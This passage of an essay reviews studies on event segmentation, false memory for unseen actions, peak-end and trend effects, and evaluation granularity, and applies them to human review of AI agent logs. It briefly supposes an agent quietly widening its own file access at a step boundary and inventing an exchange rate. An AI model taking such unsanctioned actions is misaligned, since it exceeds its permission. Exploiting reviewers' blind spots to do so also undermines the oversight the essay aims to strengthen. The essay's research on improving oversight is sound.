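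Güler and colleagues found a similar effect on people's memory for the order of pictures, but not in every task. In *Shared and distinct cognitive processes across multiple virtual navigation tasks* (2026), 24 people watched a film and then put pairs of images from it in order. They were less accurate when a boundary separated the images. In another task, where changes in a sound marked the boundaries, the same people showed no significant loss of order memory, and items on either side of a boundary did not seem further apart in time. The only one of the three expected effects to appear was better memory for the sound that accompanied items right after a boundary.

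Boundaries can also make people forget information they are deliberately keeping in mind. In *Visual event boundaries trigger forgetting despite active maintenance in visual working memory* (Ongchoco and Xu, 2024), people watched animated walks through rooms and had to remember images on the walls over a short delay. They forgot more when the walk passed through a doorway during the delay. *Knock, knock* (2026) reports that doorways weakened the links between items but did not eliminate them.

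Some faults in an agent's run can be found only by connecting distant steps. In the invoice run, the agent made an assumption about the exchange rate in the first segment and accepted a 12-dollar difference in the third. A reader has to remember the assumption across two boundaries to see why accepting the difference matters. Unlike the participants in these experiments, the reader can scroll back, but will do so only after suspecting a connection.

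### Remembering something that was never shown

Viewers who miss a gap may also fill it in. In *Event completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) showed people half-minute videos of actions such as kicking a ball or hitting a golf ball. Some videos left out the moment of contact, a gap that averaged about 11 frames, or just over a third of a second. Participants then looked at still pictures and said which they had seen in the video.

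People wrongly reported having seen the contact 74 percent of the time when the video went on to show the ball in flight, and 51 percent of the time when it went on to something unrelated, such as a person walking. A third group, who saw the ball's flight but with the parts of the video in scrambled order, made the mistake 47 percent of the time. A second experiment with new videos produced lower rates but the same pattern: 55 percent when later footage implied the contact, 28 percent when it did not, and 27 percent when the video was scrambled.

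The groups did equally well on other pictures, so the mistake made by those who saw the ball fly was specific to the moment that the later footage implied, rather than a general tendency to say yes. Around four in five responses to the contact picture were wrong even when it came first in the test, about one second after the video.

In *Filling the gap despite full attention*, Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019) told 64 students in advance to watch soccer clips for the moment when a player touched or released the ball. Each clip ended in a change of camera angle, and the students had to say whether they had seen that moment. In half the clips, the researchers had removed it by cutting the last four frames (160 milliseconds) before the camera change.

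Students still reported seeing the missing contact more often when the next shot showed the ball in flight than when it showed something unrelated, whether they responded immediately or after the clip ended. Their confidence was not especially low on these false reports. A reviewer's certainty that they saw a step is therefore poor evidence that it took place.

People might fill in the gap because they predict the kick before it happens, or because they infer it afterwards from the flying ball. To test which, Papenmeier and colleagues replaced the second shot with a blank white screen in some trials. If people were predicting the kick, they should still have reported it, but they did so no more often than when unrelated footage followed. This suggests that they inferred the kick from its result. However, the researchers note that students who knew that half the kicks might be missing may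 have stopped predicting them, so the result does not rule out prediction in ordinary viewing.

In a separate experiment, 40 students segmented the same clips. They were less likely to mark a boundary at the camera change when the ball's flight followed, and there was some evidence that this held even when the contact was missing. With nine frames missing instead of four, the difference disappeared. People seem to join two shots into one event if the gap between them is short enough. Papenmeier and colleagues interpret Newtson's deletion experiment similarly, proposing that viewers miss cuts within an event because they fill in the missing action.

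Experience does not appear to prevent this. Papenmeier and colleagues had earlier found the effect in elite referees and players as well as in novices. *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations* found it equally strong in familiar and unfamiliar contexts. People can also remember more than they saw without seeing the result of an action. In *False Memories for Ending of Events* (2023), participants more often remembered a video as continuing beyond its end if it had stopped abruptly.

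These gaps all lasted a fraction of a second, but an agent can leave out a whole procedure. *How does it end?* (Candan Şimşek, Aydın and Huff, 2024) offers the closest evidence on longer omissions. The researchers made summaries of everyday activities such as cleaning a room. Each summary lasted a little over a minute and consisted of eight-second shots, either from around event boundaries or from the middle of events. Some summaries also included the end of the whole activity, such as the person leaving the room. Participants then watched four-second clips and said whether each had been in the summary.

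People most often claimed to have seen clips they had not seen after watching a summary that included both boundary shots and the ending. Neither feature had a clear effect by itself. In a second experiment, shots of events ending led to more false recognition than shots of events beginning, which again suggests that people infer earlier actions from later ones.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from soccer clips. People who saw boundary summaries had to reject clips from the middle of events, while the others had to reject clips from boundaries. The clips from the middle may have been harder to reject because moments between boundaries are less distinctive. But that cannot explain why adding the ending made a difference, because the test clips stayed the same.

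Reviewers often read a few of an agent's milestones and then its final report, which resembles the summaries that produced the most false recognition. In the invoice run, a tidy list of unpaid invoices might lead a reader to think the agent had checked for double billing when it hadn't. Nobody has shown this effect with a log, and a reader can search the text for the missing check.

Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people who review video evidence should hide what happened after the disputed action, for instance behind a white screen. Similarly, before opening an agent's report, a reviewer could decide whether the agent had carried out a check. This method is better for judging whether something happened than whether a step was wise, because later steps may contain the information needed to judge the step's wisdom.

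### Targets that are harder to see at boundaries

Huff, Papenmeier and Zacks (2012), in *Visual target detection is impaired at event boundaries*, found that viewers detected a target less accurately when it appeared at a boundary, although the deletion experiment might suggest that people are more alert in general at boundaries. The task was different from the one in the deletion experiment. Viewers watched animated soccer clips and had to keep track of 4 of the 10 players while also watching for a target that appeared for 120 milliseconds. The researchers created boundaries by having the ball pass from one team to the other.

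Viewers in one task had to notice cuts, which remove part of the action they are already following, while those in the other had to notice a target that had nothing to do with the game. Huff and colleagues suggest that at a boundary, viewers concentrate on the content of the event at the expense of other information, which would explain both results.

Baldwin and Pederson (2016), in *Attentional Enhancement at Event Boundaries*, tested a related explanation. Viewers can easily miss a small target if they are looking at another part of the screen, so the study used a change that affected the whole picture equally. Viewers responded faster to this change at boundaries than in the middle of events. This supports the view that attention increases at a boundary but is concentrated on one part of the screen.

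*Boundedness in Event Cognition* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the others. People watching videos reacted more slowly to a brief interruption near the end of an event than to one at its midpoint. The difference appeared for activities with a natural endpoint, such as building a sandcastle, but not in the same way for open-ended ones, such as playing with sand. Perhaps viewers become absorbed in seeing a goal completed and notice the interruption only afterwards. Or the moments just before a boundary may differ from the boundary itself, which would make the experiments hard to compare directly.

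People at an event boundary seem to be good at noticing breaks in the main action but can be worse at noticing something unrelated. If this extends to reading logs, a reviewer would probably notice that an agent had started the wrong subtask, but might miss an unrelated change to a setting at that moment, such as the agent giving itself wider access to files.

### Do people who use smaller units judge better?

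It is unclear whether marking more boundaries would help people notice what they miss between them. In Newtson's 1973 experiment, viewers who marked smaller units were more confident, but the experiment did not test their accuracy. In his later experiment with a construction toy, however, the viewers with the most money at stake marked the fewest units and were no less confident in their impressions of the builder. Newtson concluded that the relation between unit size and judgment is indirect.

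Memory tests provide better evidence for smaller units. Lassiter, Stone and Rogers (1988), in *Memorial consequences of variation in behavior perception*, asked people to divide a film of a person's actions into fine, natural or coarse units and then tested their memory of it. People who used fine units remembered the most details of the actions, and those who used coarse units remembered the fewest. Fine units still had an advantage over coarse ones in a second study, which also gave participants misleading information after the film.

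But when Lassiter and colleagues asked about details that were not part of the action, people who had used coarse units did better than people who had used fine ones. Asking a reviewer to judge every step could therefore improve their memory of what the agent did but weaken their memory of the circumstances, such as a warning on the screen that the agent never dealt with.

People can mark many units in a film and still remember less of it. In Newtson's noise experiment, people who counted backward aloud marked nearly as many units as those who watched undisturbed, but they answered 56 percent of the questions correctly on a difficult multiple-choice test about the films, compared with 65 percent for the undisturbed group. A busy reviewer might similarly keep giving a verdict on each step while remembering less of what the steps contained.

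### Judging archers

To test accuracy directly, Newtson used films of archery students, because their instructor's long-term records of how often they hit the target gave him an independent measure of their skill. The films showed the archers from the side, without the target, so viewers had to judge skill from the movements alone. Fifty-eight people watched eight archers shoot five arrows each, pressed a button whenever an archer completed a step in shooting, and rated each archer's skill on a four-point scale.

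The analysis covered only the two archers who hit a target at sixty yards at least 75 percent of the time and the two who hit it at most 25 percent of the time. Newtson left out the other four because viewers could not reliably tell the middle levels of skill apart.

Newtson separated two kinds of accuracy. A judge can rank the archers correctly but rate them all too generously, or get the average right but the ranking wrong. To measure ranking, he correlated each person's four ratings with the archers' actual levels, so that 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 meant none. The average correlation was 0.52.

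In a related study, some of the same people had segmented one film into both fine and coarse units. Newtson subtracted each person's coarse count from their fine count to measure how much they could vary unit size. This flexibility correlated at 0.28 with ranking the archers correctly, but had almost no relation to judging their average level. The correlation accounts for only about 8 percent of the differences between people, though it suggests that the ability to vary unit size may matter more than a habit of using small units.

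Newtson then asked whether accurate judges did well because of the moments they picked out. He took the quarter of viewers who had ranked the archers most accurately, found the points they had tended to mark as boundaries, and made a still picture of each. New participants saw only these stills, each for as long as the archer had taken to reach the next one. They ranked the archers about as accurately as people who had seen the continuous film, with an average of 0.51 compared with 0.52.

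A few well-chosen moments thus seemed to contain most of what an ordinary judge could use. Ordinary judges who saw them still scored lower than the people who had supplied the boundaries, who averaged 0.90. Newtson concluded that seeing the right moments is necessary but not sufficient for accurate judgment. Some of the difference may have been luck, because he had selected the people who supplied the boundaries for their high scores, and each score rested on only four ratings.

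He also made stills from the boundaries of inaccurate judges, and people who saw those gave less accurate ratings overall. Newtson warned against reading much into this comparison, because accurate judges agree on the right answer while inaccurate ones may go wrong for many reasons. Combining the inaccurate judges' boundaries could therefore produce a confusing set of pictures that matched nobody's view of the performance.

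He also called the conclusions highly speculative and thought the methods might prove more valuable than the findings. None of the groups saw stills from between the boundaries, so the experiment cannot show that boundary moments were better than others for judging archers. An archer's stance and grip are visible for several seconds at a time, so many frames might have shown them equally well. An agent's wrong assumption, by contrast, may appear in only one line of its log.

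### Checklists and overall ratings

Newtson's judges gave each archer one rating for the whole performance. When a medical trainee carries out a procedure or interviews a patient, an expert examiner can likewise give one overall ("global") rating, or an examiner can tick off each required step on a checklist. The examiner watches everything in both cases, so only the size of the unit being judged changes.

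A checklist requires less expertise from the examiner and shows trainees exactly what they left out. But it can penalize efficient work. An experienced doctor who reaches the right diagnosis with four well-chosen questions would earn fewer ticks than a student who asks all twenty on the list. An expert giving an overall rating can recognize that the shorter interview was better.

The experiments on event completion suggest a reason to keep some checklist items. An examiner who watches a smooth procedure with a good result might believe that the trainee confirmed the patient's identity at the start, even if that never happened. Having to tick that item at the time would make the mistake less likely. A reviewer of the invoice run could still give one overall verdict, but only after pointing to the step where the agent checked for double billing.

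## How does a verdict on the whole differ from the sum of verdicts on its parts?

A reviewer could reach a verdict on a run by averaging the scores they gave its segments, or by reading everything and giving one overall rating, as Newtson's judges did with the archers. These two methods would be interchangeable if people formed overall ratings by averaging what they had seen. Psychologists have tested this mostly with pain, noise, films and moods, because participants can report how each moment feels and rate the whole experience afterwards. Overall ratings follow the average, but they also depend on the most intense moment, the ending, and whether things were getting better or worse.

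### Peaks, endings and length

Kahneman et al. (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, describe an early experiment with short, plotless films, whose subjects ranged from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers continuously reported how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, then rated the whole film. A weighted average of their ratings at the most intense moment and the final moment predicted the overall rating well, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. The length of the film had no independent effect, which they call duration neglect.

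People can prefer an experience that contains more pain if it ends less painfully. Participants who held a hand in very cold water were more willing to repeat a longer trial that ended slightly less painfully than a shorter trial without that ending.

Suppose a person feels pain of 8 out of 10 for three minutes, then 5 out of 10 for a fourth. The fourth minute raises total pain from 24 to 29, but it lowers the average from 8 to 7.25 and the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6.5. By either average, the longer episode counts as less painful. Similarly, an agent that makes three serious errors and then a minor one has done more harm than an agent that stops after three, but its average error is smaller. Averaging the verdicts on a run's parts therefore ignores length, just as people tend to.

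Researchers disagree about how much people neglect duration. *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000) sets out where the three psychologists agree and where they don't. Kahneman's evidence includes a study of colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 67 minutes. About a month later, 89 patients said whether they would choose another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray, and their choices had almost no correlation (0.01) with how long the procedure had taken. Ariely and Loewenstein object that 83 percent of the patients had received drugs, some of which can distort the sense of time. They add that even the peak and the end explained less than 4 percent of the variation in choices.

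All three agree that people consider duration when something draws their attention to it. A log with numbered steps may draw a reviewer's attention to duration, but a one-page report on the result does not.

The peak-end rule has broader support. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from earlier research. Peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with the overall rating (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). This effect was stronger than that of the trend, the variability, the first moment or the least intense moment. Duration had essentially no effect.

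However, the average of all the moments predicted overall ratings about as well as the peak and end did. An experience with a high average usually has a high peak and a good ending, so a correlation of 0.58 does not show that people give those moments extra weight. To show that, researchers have to compare experiences with the same average or control for the average statistically.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, took the second approach in a preregistered analysis, with hypotheses published in advance. Over four weeks, 1,889 people in four samples made 131,575 reports of their mood, several a day, and afterwards judged how happy they had been. Peaks and endings influenced these judgments beyond the effect of average mood. Earlier studies of everyday mood had given mixed results, and most had fewer than 80 participants.

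The effect also depended on how the researchers worded the question and how long a period they counted as a peak or an ending. The best and last weeks had more influence than the best and last single moments. If the same is true of reviewing, a bad segment could affect an overall verdict more than a single bad step would.

### Getting better or worse

In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) tested whether the order of moments in a painful experience affects how people rate the whole. He applied a heated probe to the forearms of 20 volunteers for 10 or 14 seconds at a time, keeping the temperature constant or moving it between 45 and 48 degrees Celsius in various patterns. The volunteers rated the overall pain of each trial from 0 to 100. Their ratings depended mainly on the final intensity and on whether the pain was rising or falling in the second half.

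A second experiment used pressure instead of heat. After 42 separate patterns, which took about an hour, participants also rated the pain of the whole session. They had judged each pattern largely by its shape, but their rating of the session followed the average intensity. The experiment could not test this properly, because the patterns came in random order and each person gave only one rating of the session. Still, the results suggest that people judge a collection of separate episodes differently from one continuous episode.

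### The arithmetic of cutting an experience into parts

In *On the Making of an Experience*, Ariely and Zauberman (2000) turned this suggestion into two assumptions. The first is that people remember their overall evaluation of an episode after it ends, but not its shape. The second is that when people evaluate several episodes together, they rely more on the average of the individual evaluations than on their order.

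They imagine a play that someone enjoys more and more, with momentary ratings of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Suppose the person's overall rating is halfway between the average rating and the last one. The average is 6.5 and the last rating is 9, so the overall rating is 7.75. If the play instead gets steadily worse, from 9 down to 4, the average is still 6.5 but the last rating is 4, so the overall rating is 5.25.

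The improving play can be divided into three acts: 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9. The first act averages 4.5 and ends at 5, so it scores 4.75. The other two score 6.75 and 8.75. If the person averages the three act scores, the play gets 6.75. The acts of the worsening play score 8.25, 6.25 and 4.25, which average 6.25.

| How the play is divided | Improving (4 to 9) | Worsening (9 to 4) | Difference |
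|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous whole | 7.75 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| Three acts, then averaged | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Six single moments, then averaged | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The difference shrinks because each act is short, so its ending must be close to its average. In this example, a part with *m* moments scores (*m* − 1)/4 points above its average if the play is improving, and the same amount below if it is worsening. This gap is 1.25 points for the whole play, 0.25 for an act of two moments and zero for a single moment.

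This result assumes that people average the acts. If they gave extra weight to the last act, as they did to the last moment, the improving play would again score 7.75, halfway between 6.75 and 8.75, and the worsening play would again score 5.25. Dividing the play would then have changed nothing, so only an experiment can show whether people judge separate parts more evenly.

### Annoying sounds

Ariely and Zauberman played unpleasant sounds, similar to an emergency broadcast signal, to 54 students. Each sound was made up of five-second stretches, each at a constant volume. Across the stretches, the volume followed one of four patterns: rising, falling, falling then rising, or rising then falling. The total intensity was always the same. Every student heard each pattern both as a continuous sound and with five-second silent gaps, and rated its overall annoyance from 0 to 100.

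The comparison tested the effects of both the gaps and the act of rating. Some students, chosen at random, gave only the overall ratings. The others also moved a marker on a screen throughout each sound to show how annoying it was at that moment.

| Overall annoyance | Continuous | With gaps | Rated only at the end | Also rated throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume rising at the end | 81.5 | 74.3 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
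| Volume falling at the end | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| Difference | 30.2 | 15.5 | 27.6 | 18.5 |

Silent gaps cut the effect of the pattern roughly in half. Rating the sound throughout reduced it by about a third, even though those students heard the same sounds as the others. Neither change affected how annoyed the students were on average.

The evidence is weaker for the effect of rating than for the effect of the gaps. Neither the drop from 79.6 to 76.2 nor the rise from 52.0 to 57.7 would pass a conventional two-sided significance test on its own, although a test across all four patterns gave a clear result. The problem with the gaps is that silence gives listeners a rest and lengthens the experience, so it may have changed how annoying the sounds were as well as how students combined them.

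A second experiment avoided the problem of the gaps. Ariely and Zauberman had 120 students watch the values of investment portfolios, supposedly chosen to suit each student's preferences, and rate their satisfaction with their performance as investors. The values changed either smoothly or in five distinct steps over the same length of time. Again, dividing the changes into steps and asking for continuous ratings each weakened the effect of the pattern, this time with clear statistical support for both.

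Ariely and Zauberman suspect that people who rate an experience as it unfolds divide it into parts on their own, such as a quiet period, a louder one and a very loud one. If so, continuous rating is a kind of segmentation task without the instruction to look for boundaries. But nobody asked the students where they saw boundaries, and rating each moment may simply have helped them remember the early ones.

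A later paper, *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003), reports four more experiments in which dividing an experience reduced the effect of its trend and made people weight its parts more equally. Placing the breaks at high or low points also changed both the overall evaluation and people's predictions of what would come next. These experiments extend the finding but are not an independent replication, because the same two researchers ran the earlier ones.

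If the effect carries over to oversight, asking reviewers to score each segment will change their overall verdict. Compared with reviewers who read straight through, they would give a lower overall rating to an agent that starts badly and recovers, and a higher one to an agent whose work deteriorates. A developer who compares overall ratings from two groups of reviewers would need to know whether both groups had also scored the segments.

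### Judging work instead of feelings

Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely (2006) found in *Hedonic versus informational evaluations* that people favored improving sequences more strongly when they rated their feelings than when they made an evaluative judgment for information. The weight they gave to different parts also depended on whether they were describing or predicting, and whether they were judging the experience itself or its source. A person who reviews an agent's run is evaluating it rather than reporting how pleasant it was to read, so the figures from sounds and pain may exaggerate what would happen in oversight.

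Trends can still have a large effect on judgments of work. In *Evaluating Dynamic Performance* (Reb and Cropanzano, 2007), 64 business students played supervisors and rated imaginary salespeople from −100 to +100. For each salesperson, they saw 26 weekly figures for revenue compared with the company's long-term average. Some figures improved or declined by about 150 dollars a week, while others stayed flat, dipped and recovered, or rose and fell back.

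| Pattern over 26 weeks | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Improving | 25 |
| Declining, then improving | 12 |
| Flat | 2 |
| Improving, then declining | −1 |
| Declining | −17 |

The average revenue was the same in every row. Reb and Cropanzano had also told the students to rate past performance only, displayed a reminder in bright red letters, and asked for a separate recommendation about promotion so that students could express their expectations about the future there. The trend affected the ratings anyway. In several cases, an improving salesperson got as good a rating as a declining colleague who had brought in 46,800 dollars more over the half-year.

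Average performance still mattered far more than the trend, accounting for about 58 percent of the variation in ratings compared with 5 percent. Whether someone's results were steady or erratic did not affect the ratings, though the difference in steadiness may have been too small for the students to notice.

The format of the figures also changed the verdict. Students who saw a table separated good performers from bad ones more sharply than students who saw a graph. The table group gave salespeople with high averages 70 points and those with low averages −76, while the graph group gave 48 and −29. Reviewers might similarly be less sensitive to the overall quality of an agent's work when a dashboard plots its progress than when they see a plain list of results.

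The participants were students rating invented employees, with little reason to be accurate, and evidence from real workplaces is mixed. The design may also have inflated the effect, because each student saw dozens of profiles that differed in trend. Kahneman argues in the joint comment that such experiments draw people's attention to a feature they might otherwise overlook. He was writing about duration, but the argument also applies to trend. A reviewer judging a single run has no other trend to compare it with, and so might overlook it.

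Studies of voters give more direct evidence that people can overweight an ending without intending to. *Substituting the End for the Whole* (Healy and Lenz, 2014) used surveys and experiments to study why the economy in an election year affects US presidential elections more than growth over the whole term. Voters said they wanted to judge the whole term, but they lacked figures for it and used the more familiar final year instead. A reviewer who has just read an agent's closing report is in a similar position, and a short record of the whole run beside the report might help.

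Scientists judging evidence also gave extra weight to what came last. In *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?*, undergraduates and academics read about two studies with conflicting results. Both groups relied more on the second result, although the researchers had predicted that they would hold on to the first. This happened because a failed replication reduced their trust in an effect more than a failed first experiment did. The task involved no pleasure or pain, so ending effects are not limited to judgments about feelings.

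Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people evaluated costly decisions more favorably when a success followed than when a failure followed, even if the decision had not caused the outcome. Similarly, someone who scores the segments of a run after learning that the customer was happy may score all of them too generously. This is a different problem from giving the last segment too much weight, and averaging the segment scores would not remove it.

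None of these experiments asked people to judge a conversation or an AI agent's run. They give good reason to expect that order and endings will affect reviewers, but they don't show how large the effect will be.

### When the ending deserves extra weight

Giving more weight to an ending is a mistake only if the ending is no more relevant to the question than the rest, and often it is more relevant. Someone who needs correct books can reasonably ignore the agent's deletion of a record in the invoice run, because the agent later restored it and the final records are the same as if the deletion had never happened. Averaging in a low score for the matching segment would make the books seem worse than they are.

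The final *state* of the work deserves the weight, though, and that is not always what the reviewer reads last. The last segment of the invoice run is a well-written summary. Suppose a reviewer scores the five segments out of ten, with 5 for gathering the data, 8 for matching, 3 for resolving mismatches, and 9 each for the totals and the report. The average is 6.8. Ariely and Zauberman's illustrative rule, which gives half the weight to the last score, produces 7.9. The increase would come entirely from the quality of the summary, and the accounts would still contain the errors.

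The average is misleading here too. If the company is about to pay suppliers based on these figures, the 3 matters most, because good work elsewhere does not correct a mismatch that the agent wrongly accepted. Giving the worst moment a lot of weight looks like a bias when people rate their moods, but it may be what a reviewer needs to do when one bad action can spoil the result. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein similarly argue that describing the worst moment is an appropriate answer when someone asks how painful a colonoscopy was.

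Reb and Cropanzano suggest that average performance is the best basis for a bonus that rewards past work, while the trend is especially useful for predicting future work. They propose asking raters for separate judgments of the level and the trend, which a single score combines. In the invoice run, the agent grew steadily more tolerant of mismatches. A developer deciding whether to trust the agent with a run ten times as long should care about that trend even if this report turned out to be usable.

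The study of conflicting research results recommends a *time-reversal heuristic*, in which people ask whether they would reach the same conclusion if the evidence had arrived in the opposite order. Reviewers could try this on unrelated faults, such as two typing errors, where a change of verdict would suggest bias. It does not work when one step affects later ones. The agent invented an exchange rate at step 7, which influenced how it matched every euro invoice. The same guess after step 32 would have come too late to affect the matching.

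## Do people judge AI output differently when the unit changes?

The experiments with sounds and investments suggest that dividing an experience into parts can change people's overall verdict on it. Researchers who evaluate AI-written text have tested something closer to oversight by having people judge the same or similar output in pieces and as a whole. Zou and colleagues summarize the usual view that a single judgment of the whole is easy to give but hides specific errors, while judging the parts is more precise but takes more effort. The studies partly support this view, but they used different measures, and a unit that does well on one can do poorly on another.

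Agreement shows only that judges give the same verdict. *Validity* means that the verdict is correct, which researchers can check only if they know the right answer from another source. *Sensitivity to context* means that the verdict on a passage or step changes when the judge sees more of what surrounds it. Suppose three reviewers see only step 26 of the invoice run, where the agent raises the accepted difference from 2 dollars to 5 and adds a note about rounding. They might all call it harmless. In that case they would agree perfectly but be wrong, and they would probably change their verdict after reading steps 21 to 31.

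### Sentences and whole articles

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a machine translation system had matched professional translators. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time. Such a result can mean that the translations are equally good, or that the judges could not see the difference.

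To find out which, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) had nine professional translators compare the same human and machine translations. The translators saw some pairs as single sentences in random order and others as whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. One group read the Chinese original and chose the version that conveyed its meaning better. The other group saw only the English and chose the better-written version. Both groups could declare a tie.

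| Question and unit | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% | 0.14 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% | 0.13 |
| English, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% | 0.13 |
| English, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% | 0.32 |

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The machine's small lead when the translators judged meaning sentence by sentence could easily have been luck, but they preferred the human translation by a statistically significant margin when they judged whole articles.

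One article was about a new app. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A judge who sees only one sentence may have no reason to object to the name in it, but anyone who reads the whole article can tell that something is wrong.

Agreement about meaning was equally low for articles and sentences, so seeing the context changed the verdict but did not make the translators agree more. Carelessness does not explain the low agreement, because the translators missed only 1 of the 40 nonsense translations that Läubli and colleagues had planted among the articles and 5 of the 128 among the sentences. The researchers had given no guidance on how serious different errors were, and some translators declared ties far more readily than others.

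The sentence results come from only two translators per question, because Läubli and colleagues excluded sentence ratings from people who had also read the articles those sentences came from. The verdict might therefore have changed because the judges were different. However, the two translators with usable judgments of meaning for both units shifted in the same direction, together preferring the machine for 50 percent of sentences and 36 percent of articles. The study had no independent measure of quality, and its design assumed that the professional translation was better. But the three names for one app are a mistake by any standard, which gives the verdict on articles some support.

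The translators received an average of 188.75 dollars each for judging 55 articles and 120 sentences. An article has about eight sentences, so an evaluator who wants as many verdicts on whole articles as on single sentences has to pay for about eight times as much reading.

The machine in this study translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep a name consistent. Both systems and results have since changed. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual evaluation, participants could translate whole documents at once. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. It is also unclear how often context still matters. Ahrii Kim's paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* is titled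 "Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments".

### Marking errors inside a text

The WMT evaluation now has people judge both small and large units of text. The organizers divide each document into segments of roughly 100 words, keeping paragraphs intact. For most languages in 2025, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation, in which they marked each stretch of text that contained an error, labeled the error minor or major, and then scored the whole segment from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics, which also requires annotators to classify every error by type.

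Annotators who mark errors this way have to decide where each error begins and ends. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this a *unitizing* task and points out that it needs its own measures of agreement, because people can disagree about where an error's boundaries are as well as whether there is an error. The same is true of anyone who has to find the faulty part of a run with no marked segments.

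Professional annotators often disagree about the exact location of an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites results from the 2025 evaluation that used an overlap score, which reaches 100 percent when two sets of marks cover exactly the same characters. Human annotators scored only 47 percent, though this was well above the 9 to 13 percent scored by the best automatic annotators.

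WMT (2026) planned to make its 2026 human evaluation *contrastive*, meaning that annotators see several translations of the same text together. The published findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had tested the method on 97 segments from 38 English documents. Each segment had ten Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a human. Professional translators marked errors and scored translations while seeing one, two, three or four at once, and a second set of translators repeated the work.

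| Translations shown together | Seconds per segment | Average difference between annotators' scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 1.6 |

Showing three translations at once cut annotation time by 31 percent and brought the annotators' scores closer together. But the annotators also marked about a fifth fewer errors than when they saw one translation at a time. Zouhar and colleagues had no list of the true errors, so nobody can tell whether the annotators had stopped marking harmless oddities or begun to miss real mistakes. The ranking also changed a little. The human translation came fifth of ten when annotators saw translations one at a time, and third when they saw three or four together.

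In a smaller test, Zouhar and colleagues changed only the instructions and the interface, adding a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores meant. The average difference between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, a gain nearly as large as that from showing three translations. Comparisons of two granularities therefore need equally clear instructions for both, or researchers may attribute to the unit an improvement that came from better instructions.

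### Clauses and whole summaries

A long summary resembles an agent's final report because a judge must check many claims against a much longer record. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on systems that write summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 of the papers had people evaluate such summaries. In 37 of those, people gave one judgment of the whole summary, and in six they judged smaller parts. Twelve of the 44 reported how much the judges agreed.

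Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three people rated each summary as a whole, and three others marked every clause as supported by the source or not. A summary's clause-level score was the percentage of its clauses marked as supported.

| Summaries | Spread of whole-summary ratings | Spread of clause-based scores |
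|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The standard deviation of different judges' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale, was almost twice as large for whole-summary ratings as for ratings of finer units. The finer unit therefore made the scores more precise, but both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

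Some of this gain comes from averaging over many clauses. If judges didn't read the source and marked each of 25 clauses as supported with a probability of 80 percent, the standard deviation of their scores would be 8 points, about the same as in the study, but they would agree on particular clauses only by chance. Krishna and colleagues' judges agreed more often than that. All three gave the same answer for 82 percent of the clauses about stories and 74 percent of those about biomedical articles, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had chosen between the two answers with equal probability.

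To test whether clause judgments were correct, Krishna and colleagues also took 100 clauses from human-written summaries and secretly altered half of them, for instance by swapping a name or adding a "not". Judges correctly said whether the source supported the clause 93 percent of the time. Nobody ran the same check on whole-summary ratings, so the comparison shows that clause judgments are more consistent, but not that they are more often right. The altered clauses were also easier to judge than many real faults, because each alteration contradicted the source outright.

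People judging individual clauses of a summary still had to read the whole source document. They took a median of 41 seconds per clause, but 116 seconds per clause for the first five in a summary, while they were still getting to know the source. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source sped up judgments of those first clauses but made little difference afterwards. When Krishna and colleagues asked five of the judges, almost all considered it necessary to read the entire document first. A reviewer who opens an agent's log at one step will probably also need time to learn the context, so judging five steps of one run should take less time than judging one step in each of five runs.

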